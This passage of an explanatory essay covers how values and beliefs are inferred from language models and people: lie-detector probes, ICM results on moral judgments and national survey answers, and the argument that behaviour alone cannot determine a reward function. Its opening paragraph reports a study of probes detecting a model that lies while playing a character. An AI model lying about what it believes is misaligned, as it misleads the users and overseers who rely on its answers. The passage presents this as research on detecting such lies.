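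*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a target that is easier to check. It defines a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie, and tests whether probes can recover that answer while the model plays a character who denies it. The test leaves out every question on which the assistant gets the facts wrong. That makes sense for detecting lies, but the assistant's answer is then true on every remaining question, so even a perfect score would not show that a probe can find truths the assistant misses.

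### Moral opinions and the views of groups

Text is better evidence about targets that consist of what people think. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to everyday moral claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. With each of four models, ICM's labels matched people's judgments at least 81% of the time, about as well as models trained on human labels did. The collection of judgments explicitly records its participants' views, so the result doesn't show whether those views are right.

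The method did worst on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant. With one model, it raised accuracy on these from 49% to 60%, while accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 67% to 96%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The questions may also require finer distinctions than the others. One question is whether it is more pleasant to play hide and seek with a little brother who giggles throughout or with one who naps afterward without whining.

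Opinions also differ between groups. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer how people in 13 countries had answered survey questions, then gave the inferred answers to a model as examples. The model predicted each country's most common answer to new questions 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey answers. Using examples that were just as accurate but less coherent lowered the model's accuracy by about eight percentage points. Coherent examples presumably work better because they point to one recognisable outlook.

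The method was weakest for countries that the training text may represent poorly. For Nigeria, Mahbub and colleagues supplied real survey answers for the four questions on which the model was least certain. Accuracy on new questions rose by more than 30 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. These figures come from a single setting of the search, so their exact size may not hold up, but they suggest that a few well-chosen survey answers can make much of the model's existing information usable.

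### Inferring goals from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is an attempt to work out what people want from what they do, rather than from what they say they want in a survey. A program observes a person's choices and looks for a *reward function*, a list of how much the person values each outcome, that would explain those choices. The program could then help the person get the outcomes they value, even in ways they had not thought of.

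Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward function. People make mistakes, so what they do depends both on their goals and on how they turn goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann write R for the reward function, p for the *planner*, which is the person's decision procedure with all its biases, and π for the resulting behaviour:

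p(R) = π

The program observes only π. Suppose that Anna takes tea whenever someone offers her tea or coffee. Several explanations fit:

| What Anna wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | She takes what she wants most |
| Coffee | She takes what she wants least |
| Neither more than the other | She takes tea whatever she wants |
| Coffee | She usually chooses well, but takes tea out of habit |

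For any goals whatever, there is a planner that fits the behaviour, because a planner could ignore the goals and always produce π. There is also a general recipe for the person who pursues the opposite goals and always errs. Let −p be the planner that treats every goal as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

and the reversed pair fits exactly as well as the original. More observations would not help, since the argument already assumes that the program knows what Anna would do in every situation. In a substitution cipher, each new letter rules out some of the possible keys. Here, no further behaviour rules out any reward function. A program that picked the wrong one could end up working to give Anna precisely what she wants to avoid.

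When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs to the description, so simplicity hardly distinguishes the reversed pair from the original.

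Simplicity also favours the wrong kind of explanation. "She wants exactly what she does" and "she does this whatever she wants" require little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account is longer because it must also specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. For example, it would have to include the finding from one experiment that people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and that the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

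The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages. They prove that the reversed pair is about as simple as the original in such languages, but they argue only informally that the realistic account is more complex than the trivial ones.

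### What psychology could add

In practice, nobody would conclude that Anna always does the opposite of what she wants. People infer one another's goals all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number of them, plus enough data, would determine the rest.

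Researchers already build in assumptions of this kind. A common one is that people choose imperfectly but are more likely to choose better options:

P(action) ∝ e^(value of the action)

This assumption rules out a person who always errs, but it treats mistakes as random, and many human mistakes are systematic. If someone puts off going to the dentist week after week, a program using this assumption will infer that they don't much mind toothache. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues gave programs models of specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. The programs then inferred the biases and the preferences together. A program that includes a model of procrastination can allow for the possibility that the patient wants healthy teeth but keeps delaying the visit.

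Knowledge of psychology therefore narrows the choice, but experiments alone cannot supply all of that knowledge. They can measure how much the digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for chocolate. Calling the effect a *bias* requires also assuming that the digits do not change how much anyone enjoys chocolate. The measurements would fit equally well if people with high numbers really valued chocolate more.

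Asking people what they want raises the same problem, because answering is also behaviour. If Anna says she prefers coffee, her statement is evidence of her preference only if she usually means what she says and knows what she wants. That assumption is reasonable and makes speech very informative, but a program needs it before it can learn anything from her answer.

Evolution is another possible source. Some researchers explain biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time, adapted to the conditions in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that recovering people's goals this way requires assuming that those goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they do not.

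Written language may be the most practical source. Novels, advice columns and court reports are full of people interpreting other people's behaviour, and their writers have already applied the shared assumptions. A model trained on such text could learn to apply them too, which may partly explain why ICM can recover moral opinions and survey answers. But the model would learn how people judge goals and mistakes, and those judgments vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite evidence that how people assess their own values can change with the order of the questions, so even Anna might give two different accounts of what she wants.
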